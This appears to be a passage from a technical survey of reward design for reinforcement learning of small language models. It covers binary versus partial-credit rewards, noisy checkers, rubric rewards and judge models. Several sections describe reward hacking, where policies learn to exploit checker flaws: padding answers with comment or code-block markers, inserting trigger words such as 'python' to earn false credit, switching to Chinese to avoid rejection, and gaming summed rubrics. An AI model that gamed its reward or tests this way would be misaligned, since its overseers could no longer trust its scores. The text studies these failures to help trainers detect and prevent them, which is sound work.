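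There is little controlled evidence on which kind of reward trains small models better. *Binary Beats Tiered* made the comparison directly on GSM8K, but with only one run per reward. The binary reward was 1 or 0. The tiered one worked as follows, where closeness runs from 0 to 1 as the number approaches the reference:

| Answer | Right format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.2 |
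| Wrong | 1.6 + 1.2 × closeness | 1.2 × closeness |

The binary run reached 35.9% and the tiered run 33.2%, a difference of 18 problems out of 660. This difference is weak evidence for the binary reward, because three seeds of a different configuration in the same post ranged from 36.1% to 40.0%, a wider gap than the one between the rewards.

nilenso's *Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO*, also a blog post, favours partial credit. It describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in OCaml, a less common programming language. A pass/fail reward gave very little signal, so the model received credit in stages, for code that passed type-checking, compiled and passed tests. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about two in ten to seven in ten, with a smaller gain in correct programs. The post reports no completed binary run for comparison, so this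 too is weak evidence that the graded reward was better.

The post is more useful for its account of what went wrong. In one run, the model ended up filling its answers with comment markers. In another, it produced endless code-block markers because a bug gave malformed blocks a steady partial score. The model also often produced answers that earned consistent middling scores instead of attempting full solutions. Until nilenso added penalties, an apology and a nearly correct program could both score zero, so the reward did little to discourage apologies.

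The kind of partial credit probably matters more than whether there is any. Every correct program has to compile, so credit for compiling rewards a real step towards success, as did Clay and colleagues' credit for intermediate results. But a wrong answer to a word problem can be numerically close by accident, so moving closer doesn't mean the reasoning has improved. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sensibly gives 0.5 for each constraint an answer satisfies. *TASE* (2025) recommends all-or-nothing scoring when a small deviation changes the result or partial credit would mislead.

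A binary reward is a sensible default when a good share of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that, in preliminary experiments, complicated rewards were unnecessary and left room for exploitation. If almost no groups are mixed and easier prompts aren't available, partial credit is worth using, even though it requires reading the model's answers for shortcuts.

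### When the checker is wrong

A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, and a false negative is a reward of zero for a correct one. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers it rejects.

With a 0-or-1 reward, a correct answer earns $1 - \mathrm{FNR}$ on average and a wrong one earns $\mathrm{FPR}$. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't change the difference between them. If errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the expected update therefore favours correct answers when

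$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR} > 0$$

So the two error rates must add up to less than 1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this condition for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. If $J$ is zero, the expected update is zero, and if $J$ is negative, training moves the policy toward wrong answers.

Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the checker rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. A correct answer has an expected advantage of 0.7 − 0.22 = +0.48, and a wrong one has 0.1 − 0.22 = −0.12. The gap is 0.6, which equals $J$. With a perfect checker, the advantages would be +0.8 and −0.2, a gap of 1. The expected update therefore has the same direction as with a perfect checker but is 60% as large.

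Even in this case, 36% of the rewarded answers are wrong. Weak policies are especially vulnerable to false positives. If the model solved the problem only 2% of the time, 88% of the rewarded answers would be wrong, even though $J$ would be the same. The expected update would still favour correct answers, but a run would need many more samples to distinguish that small tendency from noise.

Rad and colleagues tested the condition on Qwen2.5-3B by randomly flipping the results of unit tests during training on about 10,000 Python problems. Before training, the model scored about 12.8% on 594 validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

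| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the formula predicts. At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, though by only 1.4 points. A partial explanation is that GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. When most programs are wrong, accepting 70% of the wrong ones produces a much wider spread than rejecting 70% of the few correct ones. In Rad and colleagues' formula, which assumes very large groups, the wider spread makes the push towards correct programs less than half as strong as it is with false negatives. For groups of eight, the same calculation gives about four fifths.

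Rad and colleagues also argue that noise with a positive $J$ only slows learning and doesn't change its end point. Their runs are too short to show this, since the noisy runs all finished below the noise-free ones. By their analysis, the end point depends on $J$ if training includes a KL penalty.

Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis also found that random errors are often tolerable. Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a $J$ of 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Much of that rise was probably recovery of ability that the prompt had suppressed, because *SimpleRL-Zoo* measured the same base model at 64.6% on this benchmark before any training. If 64.6% is the fairer starting point, the noise removed about a third of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed only 30% of the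 rewards, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4.

### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

Systematic errors depend on something in the answer, such as a phrase, a language or a format. They can do much more harm than random errors because the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

Suppose a checker rejects 30% of correct answers at random, and accepts a wrong answer only if it contains a certain phrase, which 1% of wrong answers do. The average false-positive rate is only 1% and $J$ is 0.69, yet a wrong answer with the phrase always earns 1, while a correct answer earns 0.7 on average. The policy can therefore earn more by using the phrase than by solving the problem, and the false-positive rate rises towards 100% as it uses the phrase more often. If the errors were random, the policy couldn't exploit them this way, because no kind of wrong answer would earn more on average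 than any other.

Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira, Vero and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, since it earned too little reward compared with answering correctly. The damage also depended on how often the model used the trigger before training, so patterns already common in the sampled rollouts are the most dangerous.

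Policies also learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In one experiment the checker rejected correct answers in English, and the model began answering in Chinese.

The policy cannot exploit every systematic error. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained models from three families on MBPP with its original, incomplete tests. They report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2, and that false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks. Sampling 16 programs per task before training was enough to predict these tasks, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

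The trainer can run the same audit on the 16 or more answers per prompt sampled before training. The trainer reads some accepted answers and some rejected ones, looking for patterns in the checker's mistakes, and then has to convert the share of mistakes in each group into the FPR and FNR. In the worked case above, 36% of accepted answers are wrong and about 8% of rejected ones are correct, but the FPR is 10% and the FNR is 30%. Because the policy's answers change during training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates again at the end.

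## Rubric rewards: writing criteria and adding them up

Many prompts have no final answer that a program could check. For example, if a parent writes that their baby has a fever, the advice should be correct, safe and easy to follow, but two good replies may have almost no sentences in common. A rubric reward suits such prompts. A judge assesses the reply on each criterion separately, and the verdicts must then be combined into a single number.

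Rubric rewards grew out of methods that gave a model written principles. According to Shan and Shao, Constitutional AI (2022) applied one fixed list of principles to every prompt, and Rule Based Rewards (2024) turned written rules for safe behaviour directly into a reward. Checklist training followed in 2025 and gave each instruction its own list of requirements. It uses a weighted checklist score to pick the better of two answers, then trains the model on such pairs with DPO. Rubric rewards use the score itself as the reward, usually in GRPO.

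### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write the criteria, but their time is scarce. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain each grade. (This is a different team from Bansal, Mohri and colleagues.) The explanations became four criteria with fixed weights: keeping the user's intent (0.35), keeping names and numbers (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being a clean single line (0.15). A judge model then scored every rollout from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on these criteria.

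A stronger model can write many more rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o or o3-mini a question with its reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could check without outside knowledge. This produced rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

Documents can replace reference answers. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, had a large model read scientific and technical documents and write questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The judge later receives the source passage, but the policy receives only the question.

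Reference material seems to matter more than the size of the model writing the rubric. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), judges chose the better answer in each of 1,147 difficult pairs. They were 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with rubrics that models wrote from the instruction alone. The models restated explicit requirements well but missed implicit ones, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. Gunjal and colleagues found no such gap in training once the rubric writer had a reference answer, probably because a good answer already meets the implicit requirements.

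A general rubric uses the same criteria for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried one with four items, such as being concise and containing correct information, and it did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. The Vanguard rubric is also general, but all its prompts pose the same narrow task. General criteria are a reasonable choice when good answers to different prompts have the same qualities, but not when each answer needs its own facts.

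### Adding up the verdicts

The usual formula is a normalised weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a longer rubric doesn't raise the maximum reward.

Gunjal and colleagues sort criteria into four categories. An answer must satisfy the essential items to be valid. Important items cover key reasoning and completeness, optional items are helpful extras, and pitfall items name common mistakes. In training, they gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9.

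Suppose a rubric for the fever prompt has these items:

- Essential, weight 5: says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care.
- Important, weight 3: asks for the baby's age and temperature.
- Important, weight 3: lists warning signs.
- Optional, weight 1: suggests fluids.
- Pitfall, weight 4: avoids recommending aspirin.

The total weight is 16. The table scores three answers, all of which avoid the pitfall.

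| Answer | Weighted sum | Zero if the essential item fails | Multiplied by 0.4 if the essential item fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: essential item and one important item | 12/16 = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B: everything except the essential item | 11/16 = 0.69 | 0 | 0.28 |
| C: essential item only | 9/16 = 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Under the plain sum, B scores almost as high as A and much higher than C. If these three answers formed a group, their mean score would be 0.67. Training would then make B slightly more probable and C less probable, which would teach the policy to leave out the urgent referral.

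Pitfalls need care because they can be scored in two ways. The example gives points for avoiding the mistake, as does *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The alternative subtracts points for making the mistake, divides by the positive weights only and raises any negative total to zero. Without the cut-off at zero, the two methods' scores differ only by a constant and a scale, and subtracting the group's mean removes the constant. With the cut-off, they can rank answers differently. Under the first method, an empty answer scores 4/16 and one that lists warning signs but recommends aspirin scores 3/16, so the policy scores higher by writing nothing. Under the alternative, both score zero.

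The sign of a weight is also easy to get wrong. One science rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' paper gives a weight of −1 to the requirement that the answer "must not" make a certain assumption. Applied literally, this takes a point from answers that meet the requirement. Scoring one good and one deliberately bad answer by hand would catch such an error before training.

### Gates on essential items

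A weighted sum lets an answer make up for any failure with enough successes elsewhere. For example, one rubric from Gunjal and colleagues' medical data concerns a patient with severe acidosis. The full correction is 780 units of bicarbonate, but the safe advice is to give about 150 in the first four hours. An answer that does the arithmetic correctly and then recommends all 780 fails an essential item and an important one, but could still earn 13 of the 22 positive points.

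A gate prevents this by setting the reward to zero when an answer fails an essential item. In the fever example, B drops from second place to last, and in a group of three its advantage changes from +0.02 to −0.44. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, one version has the same effect by subtracting 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and stopping at zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also sets the reward to zero when an answer only partly meets two or more essential items. Its full method beat a reward for correct answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks, but that comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, and the model has 30 billion parameters.

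A gate does more harm the less often a small policy passes it. If 5% of answers pass, about two thirds of groups of eight earn only zeros, as they would under a binary reward, even if the answers differ a lot on the other criteria. Requiring several essential items lowers the pass rate further, and the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues average 2.4 essential items each. A policy that meets each of two essential items 20% of the time, independently, meets both only 4% of the time, and 72% of its groups of eight then earn only zeros.

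A soft gate mostly avoids this problem. It multiplies a failing answer's reward by a fraction instead of by zero, so failing answers still differ from one another. Bansal, Amer and colleagues use soft gates in the part of their reward that comes from search results, with minimum multipliers of 0.4 and 0.5. In the fever example, a multiplier of 0.4 lowers B's reward to 0.28, the most any answer without the essential item can earn. An answer that meets only the essential item earns 5/16, or 0.31. Any answer with the essential item therefore still outranks any answer without it, as under a hard gate. This holds for any multiplier below 5/11. To get the same result with weights alone, the essential item's weight would have to rise from 5 to more than 11, the sum of the others.

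A gate can also cover a set of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes sorting a rubric into two to five groups of criteria and giving a group's combined weight only if the answer meets everything in it. To see what this does to incentives, take three criteria of weight $w$ in one group, out of a total weight $W$, and a policy that meets each with probability $p$, independently. If the policy's success rate on one of them rises by a small amount $\delta$, the expected reward rises by

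$$\frac{w\,\delta}{W} \;\text{ under the sum, and by }\; \frac{3w\,p^2\,\delta}{W} \;\text{ with grouping.}$$

At $p = 0.3$, grouping gives 27% of the incentive the sum gives. The two are equal at about $p = 0.58$, and at $p = 0.8$ grouping gives nearly twice as much as the sum. Grouping therefore suits a policy that already meets most of the criteria, but it gives a weak policy little to learn from.

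The paper's experiments on medical prompts are good evidence against the plain sum. Training Qwen3-4B on summed criteria raised its score from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics like those used in training, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of that loss. With the full method, which also cancels a group's credit when an answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care, the model reached 36.8, still far below the 54.1 it scored before training.

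Editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scoring them again showed part of the problem without any training. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by only 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation lowered either reward by less than one point, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The grouped reward can't penalise a deletion if the answer was already failing the affected group of criteria, and an untrained model probably fails most groups.

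### Separate verdicts or one overall score

The weighted sum needs a verdict on each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues call this approach explicit aggregation. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* uses one judge call per criterion. Bhattarai and colleagues have the judge score all the criteria in one call and allow partial points. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating, for instance from 1 to 10.

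Separate verdicts have a statistical advantage if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent. Bhattarai and colleagues show that the noise in the reward then has the variance of the noise in one verdict divided by

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For the fever rubric this is 256/60, or about 4.3, so averaging the five verdicts reduces noise about as much as averaging four equally weighted ones. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the criteria share, such as a bias toward confident prose.

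Storing separate verdicts also lets the trainer recompute the reward with other weights or a gate, and count how many groups would still produce an update, without calling the judge again. An overall rating doesn't show how the judge weighed a missing referral against a list of warning signs.

The available results nevertheless favour the overall rating. It gave Gunjal and colleagues their strongest results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' criteria, about as much as the full grouping method did. This is possibly because a judge giving one rating can mark an answer down heavily for a serious failure, which a fixed sum cannot do. Both findings come mainly from medicine, where a single omission can ruin an answer.

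### What *Rubrics as Rewards* found

Gunjal and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps of GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubric rewards with two simpler rewards, in which the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, either with or without a reference answer. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that a judge scores against criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The best rubric reward beat the rating without a reference by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain over a score of 30% would be about two points.

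A smaller experiment gives absolute scores. The models were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All rubric rewards in the table used the overall rating.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
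| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about 8 points to the plain rating, and the two together add 12. A rubric written from a reference has a 4.2-point advantage over the rating that uses the same reference, which is the fair comparison. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric reward "significantly surpasses" that rating, but the difference is 0.3 points.

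Other comparisons suggest that the details of a rubric matter less than one might expect. The score was 37.2% with the complete rubric, 37.2% without the pitfalls, 38.8% without the category labels, and 34.9% with only the essential items. The complete rubric scored 35.9% in another experiment, apparently with the same set-up, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. Without reference answers, rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, against 34.2% for GPT-4o's, which is encouraging for anyone without access to a large model.

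The same judge model supplied the training reward and scored the main HealthBench tests, so part of the gain could be specific to that judge. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which mostly avoids this problem because its answers are multiple choice.

In a demonstration, Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on only 51 legal cases. The model's accuracy in predicting the winner rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, compared with 76.92% for GPT-4.1 without training. The company says the test set had 41 cases, but these percentages only fit 39. On 39 cases, the model got 28 right before training and 31 after, a gain of three, and GPT-4.1 got 30.

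### Rubrics from scientific documents

Bhattarai and colleagues applied rubric rewards on a larger scale. They generated about 100,000 questions and used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with groups of 32 answers. GPT-OSS-20B scored the answers both during training and on held-out test questions. On the test, the original model earned 26.1% of the available points, a version with SFT on question–answer pairs from the same documents earned 41.8%, and the GRPO version earned 71.7%.

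Such a large difference is unlikely to be noise, even from a single run. But the test favours GRPO, which was trained to maximise this judge's score, while SFT was not. The policy may have learned the facts and terms listed in the rubrics, or the style that this judge rewards. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the judge's scores against those of people or another judge.

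They also tested transfer to four benchmarks that don't depend on the judge:

| Benchmark | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.53% | 85.44% |
| MATH | 50.06% | 52.88% |
| GPQA Main | 25.22% | 33.93% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.24% | 32.32% |

The GSM8K gain is small enough to be noise. The GPQA gains are larger, but Diamond is a subset of Main, so they are not two independent results. The untrained model scored about as well as guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. Either it could not answer them or the scorer could not read its answers. If the scorer could not read them, part of the gain would come from the model learning the answer format. Bhattarai and colleagues also didn't run the SFT model on these benchmarks, which would have shown whether the gains came from the rubric reward or from training on scientific material.

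### Criteria that a small policy can learn from

A criterion affects the update only if some answers in a group meet it and others don't. *CompoWorld* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the advantage as a sum over criteria. Leaving out the rescaling by the group's spread, it is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j\,(b_{ij} - p_j)$$

where $b_{ij}$ is 1 if rollout $i$ meets criterion $j$, and $p_j$ is the share of the group that meets it. If every rollout meets a criterion, or none does, its term is zero whatever its weight.

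The written weights can therefore be misleading. The spread that a criterion adds to the reward is proportional to $w_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$. This is 0.7 for an essential item of weight 5 that the policy meets 2% of the time, and 1.5 for an important item of weight 3 that it meets half the time, so training will mostly improve performance on the important item. Raising the essential item's weight doesn't make successes more frequent, so it is usually better to choose easier prompts or split the item into steps that the policy sometimes manages. For the fever prompt, the steps could be recommending a doctor at all and naming the age at which a fever becomes urgent.

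Bansal, Amer and colleagues measured how often different rewards varied within a group of answers from their untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model. A reward based only on whether the model found the right document varied in just 6.5% of groups. A graded score for the search results raised this to 41.4%, and adding the expert rubric raised it to about 44%. After training on the graded score alone, 71.9% of questions had an answer among the top three documents, the same as with no rewriting. Training with the rubric as well raised this to between 73.6% and 74.0%, and varying the rubric's weight from 15% to 45% of the reward made hardly any difference. The rubric improved the results while adding little variation, so what the criteria reward matters as well as how often they separate the answers.

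A criterion also has to be checkable. Zhang and colleagues ask for yes-or-no items with one requirement each, written before anyone has seen the candidate answers. "Recommends about 150 units over the first four hours" is much easier to judge than "gives an appropriate dose". A program can check some items, so they don't depend on a judge's accuracy or add to its cost. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, programs check every criterion except whether a refusal was appropriate. Yu and colleagues have a model extract a value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program then compares the two.

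Finally, criteria should be as independent as possible. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises the plain sum for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist when some items depend on others. In the bicarbonate rubric, one item rewards the correct formula and another the calculation steps, so a single line of arithmetic earns 8 of the 22 positive points. A small model therefore gains more from learning to write that line than from recommending the safe dose, which earns 5. Scoring the pre-training sample one criterion at a time would reveal such overlaps, because the overlapping items would nearly always receive the same verdict. The trainer can then merge the items or divide one weight between them.

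## Choosing the model that scores the answers

The same rubric can produce different policies depending on which model applies it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues and changed only the judge. Across five judges, accuracy on half of GPQA-Diamond ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%, averaged over five training seeds. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to 0.296 with the worst judge and 0.339 with the best, so the best judge produced about twice the gain.

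A larger judge isn't necessarily better. In *QUBRIC* (2026), policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge were about as good as those trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge or a leading commercial model. How the trainer gets a numerical score from the judge can matter more than its size.

### Four ways to get a score

The table compares the main options. A forward pass is one reading of a text by the model, without writing anything.

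| Method | Training data | Score | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Pairs of better and worse answers | One number | One forward pass |
| Written verdict | None | Yes/no or a rating | Writing text, often once per criterion |
| Yes/No probabilities | None | A probability per criterion | One forward pass per criterion |
| Linear probe | Labelled verdicts | A probability per criterion | One forward pass per criterion |

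A preference reward model is a language model with a linear layer on top that outputs one number. Its usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

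If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores for different prompts have no common zero. GRPO works without one because it compares answers to the same prompt. According to Pan and colleagues, this kind of scorer has two weaknesses. It gives no reasons for its scores, and training the new layer can distort what the pretrained model had learned, which makes the scorer less reliable on unfamiliar text.

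A judge that writes its verdict needs no training, but it is slow and sometimes writes something the trainer can't parse. If it also writes a critique, the order matters. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, which did best in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict before the critique. The advantage was clearest with a 3-billion-parameter judge, possibly because a weak judge that writes its critique first makes mistakes there that lead to a wrong verdict.

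The trainer can also ask the judge a yes-or-no question and read the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" instead of having it write an answer. The score is $P(\text{Yes})/(P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No}))$. Two answers that would both get a written "Yes" can then score 0.95 and 0.60. Liu, Harrington and colleagues averaged ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 gives 3.4. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

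A linear probe scores an answer using the judge's hidden states instead of its written output. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes for each token it reads. The trainer gives the frozen judge the question, the answer and one criterion, takes the hidden state $h$ at the last token, and computes the score $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Only $w$ and $b$ need training, on examples labelled by people or a stronger model.

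Trainers can also combine judges, though averaging alone may not help. Liu, Harrington and colleagues got HealthBench scores of 0.296 and 0.338 when they trained with each of two judges separately, and 0.307 when they averaged the two. The score rose to 0.347 when they left out the roughly 5% of rollouts on which the judges disagreed most. Their full method, which also gives more weight to the more confident judge, reached 0.364. But one of the two training judges also graded the HealthBench answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the full method beat the best single judge by 0.6 points.

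### How many verdicts a run needs

The number of verdicts is the number of prompts processed times the group size times the number of criteria per rubric. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained for 800 steps with 8 prompts per step, 4 rollouts per prompt and about 7.5 criteria per rubric, which comes to 25,600 rollouts and about 192,000 verdicts. Groups of 16 would raise the number of verdicts to about 768,000.

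Scoring the whole rubric in one call would need only 25,600 calls. A judge that compares answers in pairs needs 6 comparisons for a group of 4 and 120 for a group of 16.

Scoring 500 answers with GPT-4o cost Xie and colleagues about $2.43. At that price, scoring all 25,600 rollouts would cost about $124, which is affordable for one run, but a project may need dozens. The provider can also retire a commercial judge. This happened to Claude Sonnet 4, the main test judge in *QUBRIC*, so the paper's later experiments used a newer version, which also rescored the comparison models.

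### Qwen3 judges from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Xie and colleagues tested how well small Qwen3 models reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts. They built two datasets:

- PointRubric has 1,042 general questions with six criteria each, two strict requirements of weight 3 and four softer ones of weight 1. Each question has four answers, including one written to meet every criterion and one written to fail most of them.
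- RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions with 6 to 11 criteria each. Each question has two answers, the reference answer and one from Qwen3-4B.

The table shows agreement with GPT-4o on held-out questions. For PointRubric, agreement is the weighted share of matching verdicts. For the science set, it is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "Yes" and "No" verdicts. F1 accounts for both missed and mistaken verdicts, and a macro-F1 of 1 means perfect agreement.

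| Judge | PointRubric: written | Yes/No | Probe | Science: written | Yes/No | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

On the science set, even the smallest probe agreed with GPT-4o more often than the 8-billion-parameter model did with either of the other methods. But the probes had an advantage, because they had been trained on GPT-4o's labels and the other judges had not. After SFT on the same kind of labels, the 1.7-billion model's written verdicts reached 0.902 on PointRubric, above its probe, but only 0.708 on the science set. SFT trained the model to write all the verdicts for an answer at once, but the test required one at a time, which may have lowered its scores.

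The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge mostly erred by accepting criteria that the answers didn't meet. On the science set, 33.7% of its written verdicts wrongly accepted a criterion and 4.2% wrongly rejected one. For example, it accepted an answer that named nuclear fusion as the source of a star's energy, although the criterion also required an explanation of how mass becomes energy. The probe wrongly accepted 6.7% and wrongly rejected 9.0%.

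A probe needs few labels. With 100 training questions instead of 1,000, the 1.7-billion probe still reached 0.805. Its agreement fell to 0.741 when Xie and colleagues added answers from other models, Mistral and OLMo, to the science test, and was probably lower on the new answers alone. A policy's answers also change during training, so a probe may become less accurate over a run.

GPT-4o's labels are imperfect. In a human check of 600 PointRubric verdicts, agreement was 90.9% by weight. On about 100 answers, GPT-5 agreed with GPT-4o at a macro-F1 of only 0.853. A probe that scores 0.835 against GPT-4o's labels is therefore close to the point where further gains may come only from copying GPT-4o's mistakes.

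### What the judges taught

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science prompts with each of five judges, keeping everything else the same. They fitted a new probe for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge on the 500 answers that GPT-4o had labelled for $2.43. GPT-4o scored the resulting policies on 100 other prompts.

| Judge during training | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
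| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Training with each judge more than doubled the score, a gain far too large to be noise. Some of the gain probably comes from the base model learning to answer the question at all.

The ranking of the judges is much less certain, because each row is a single run with one seed. The intervals only show how much the score depends on the choice of 100 test prompts. The 1.7-billion probe leads the 8-billion written judge by 0.049, about one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. It leads the 8-billion probe by 0.137, or 2.7 standard errors, but this is weaker evidence than a 2.7-standard-error gap would usually be, because it is the largest of ten possible comparisons between the judges.

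Zhang, Li and colleagues' repeated runs on rubrics from the same science collection had standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.019, which gives a rough idea of the noise between runs. If Xie and colleagues' runs vary as little, the 0.137 gap is probably real, but only more seeds could confirm it. The results support using a small probe in place of the 8-billion-parameter written judge, but they don't show that the probe trains better policies.

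The savings in judge time are clearer. Up to step 800, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe used 2.33 hours of judge time and the 8-billion-parameter written judge used 24.98 hours, 10.7 times as much. The whole run was only about a fifth shorter, at 8 hours 52 minutes against 11 hours 12 minutes, because judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took just as long. The two judges differ in both size and method, so the comparison can't show how much of the saving comes from using a probe.

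Members of the research team also compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion probe in 72 cases and the starting policy in 6, with 13 ties and 9 unsure. This is good evidence that training improved the answers, but it doesn't show which judge is best, because the comparison left out the other trained policies. On GPQA-Diamond, which needs no judge, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, a gain of about ten questions out of 198.

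### Why a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

The 8-billion probe agreed best with GPT-4o on the science set, yet its policy scored lowest. Xie and colleagues suggest that its scores had saturated, meaning that nearly every rollout got close to the maximum. They examined eight groups of four rollouts for each of three judges at step 800:

| Judge | Mean reward | Standard deviation within a group | Groups with all rewards above 0.95 |
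|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

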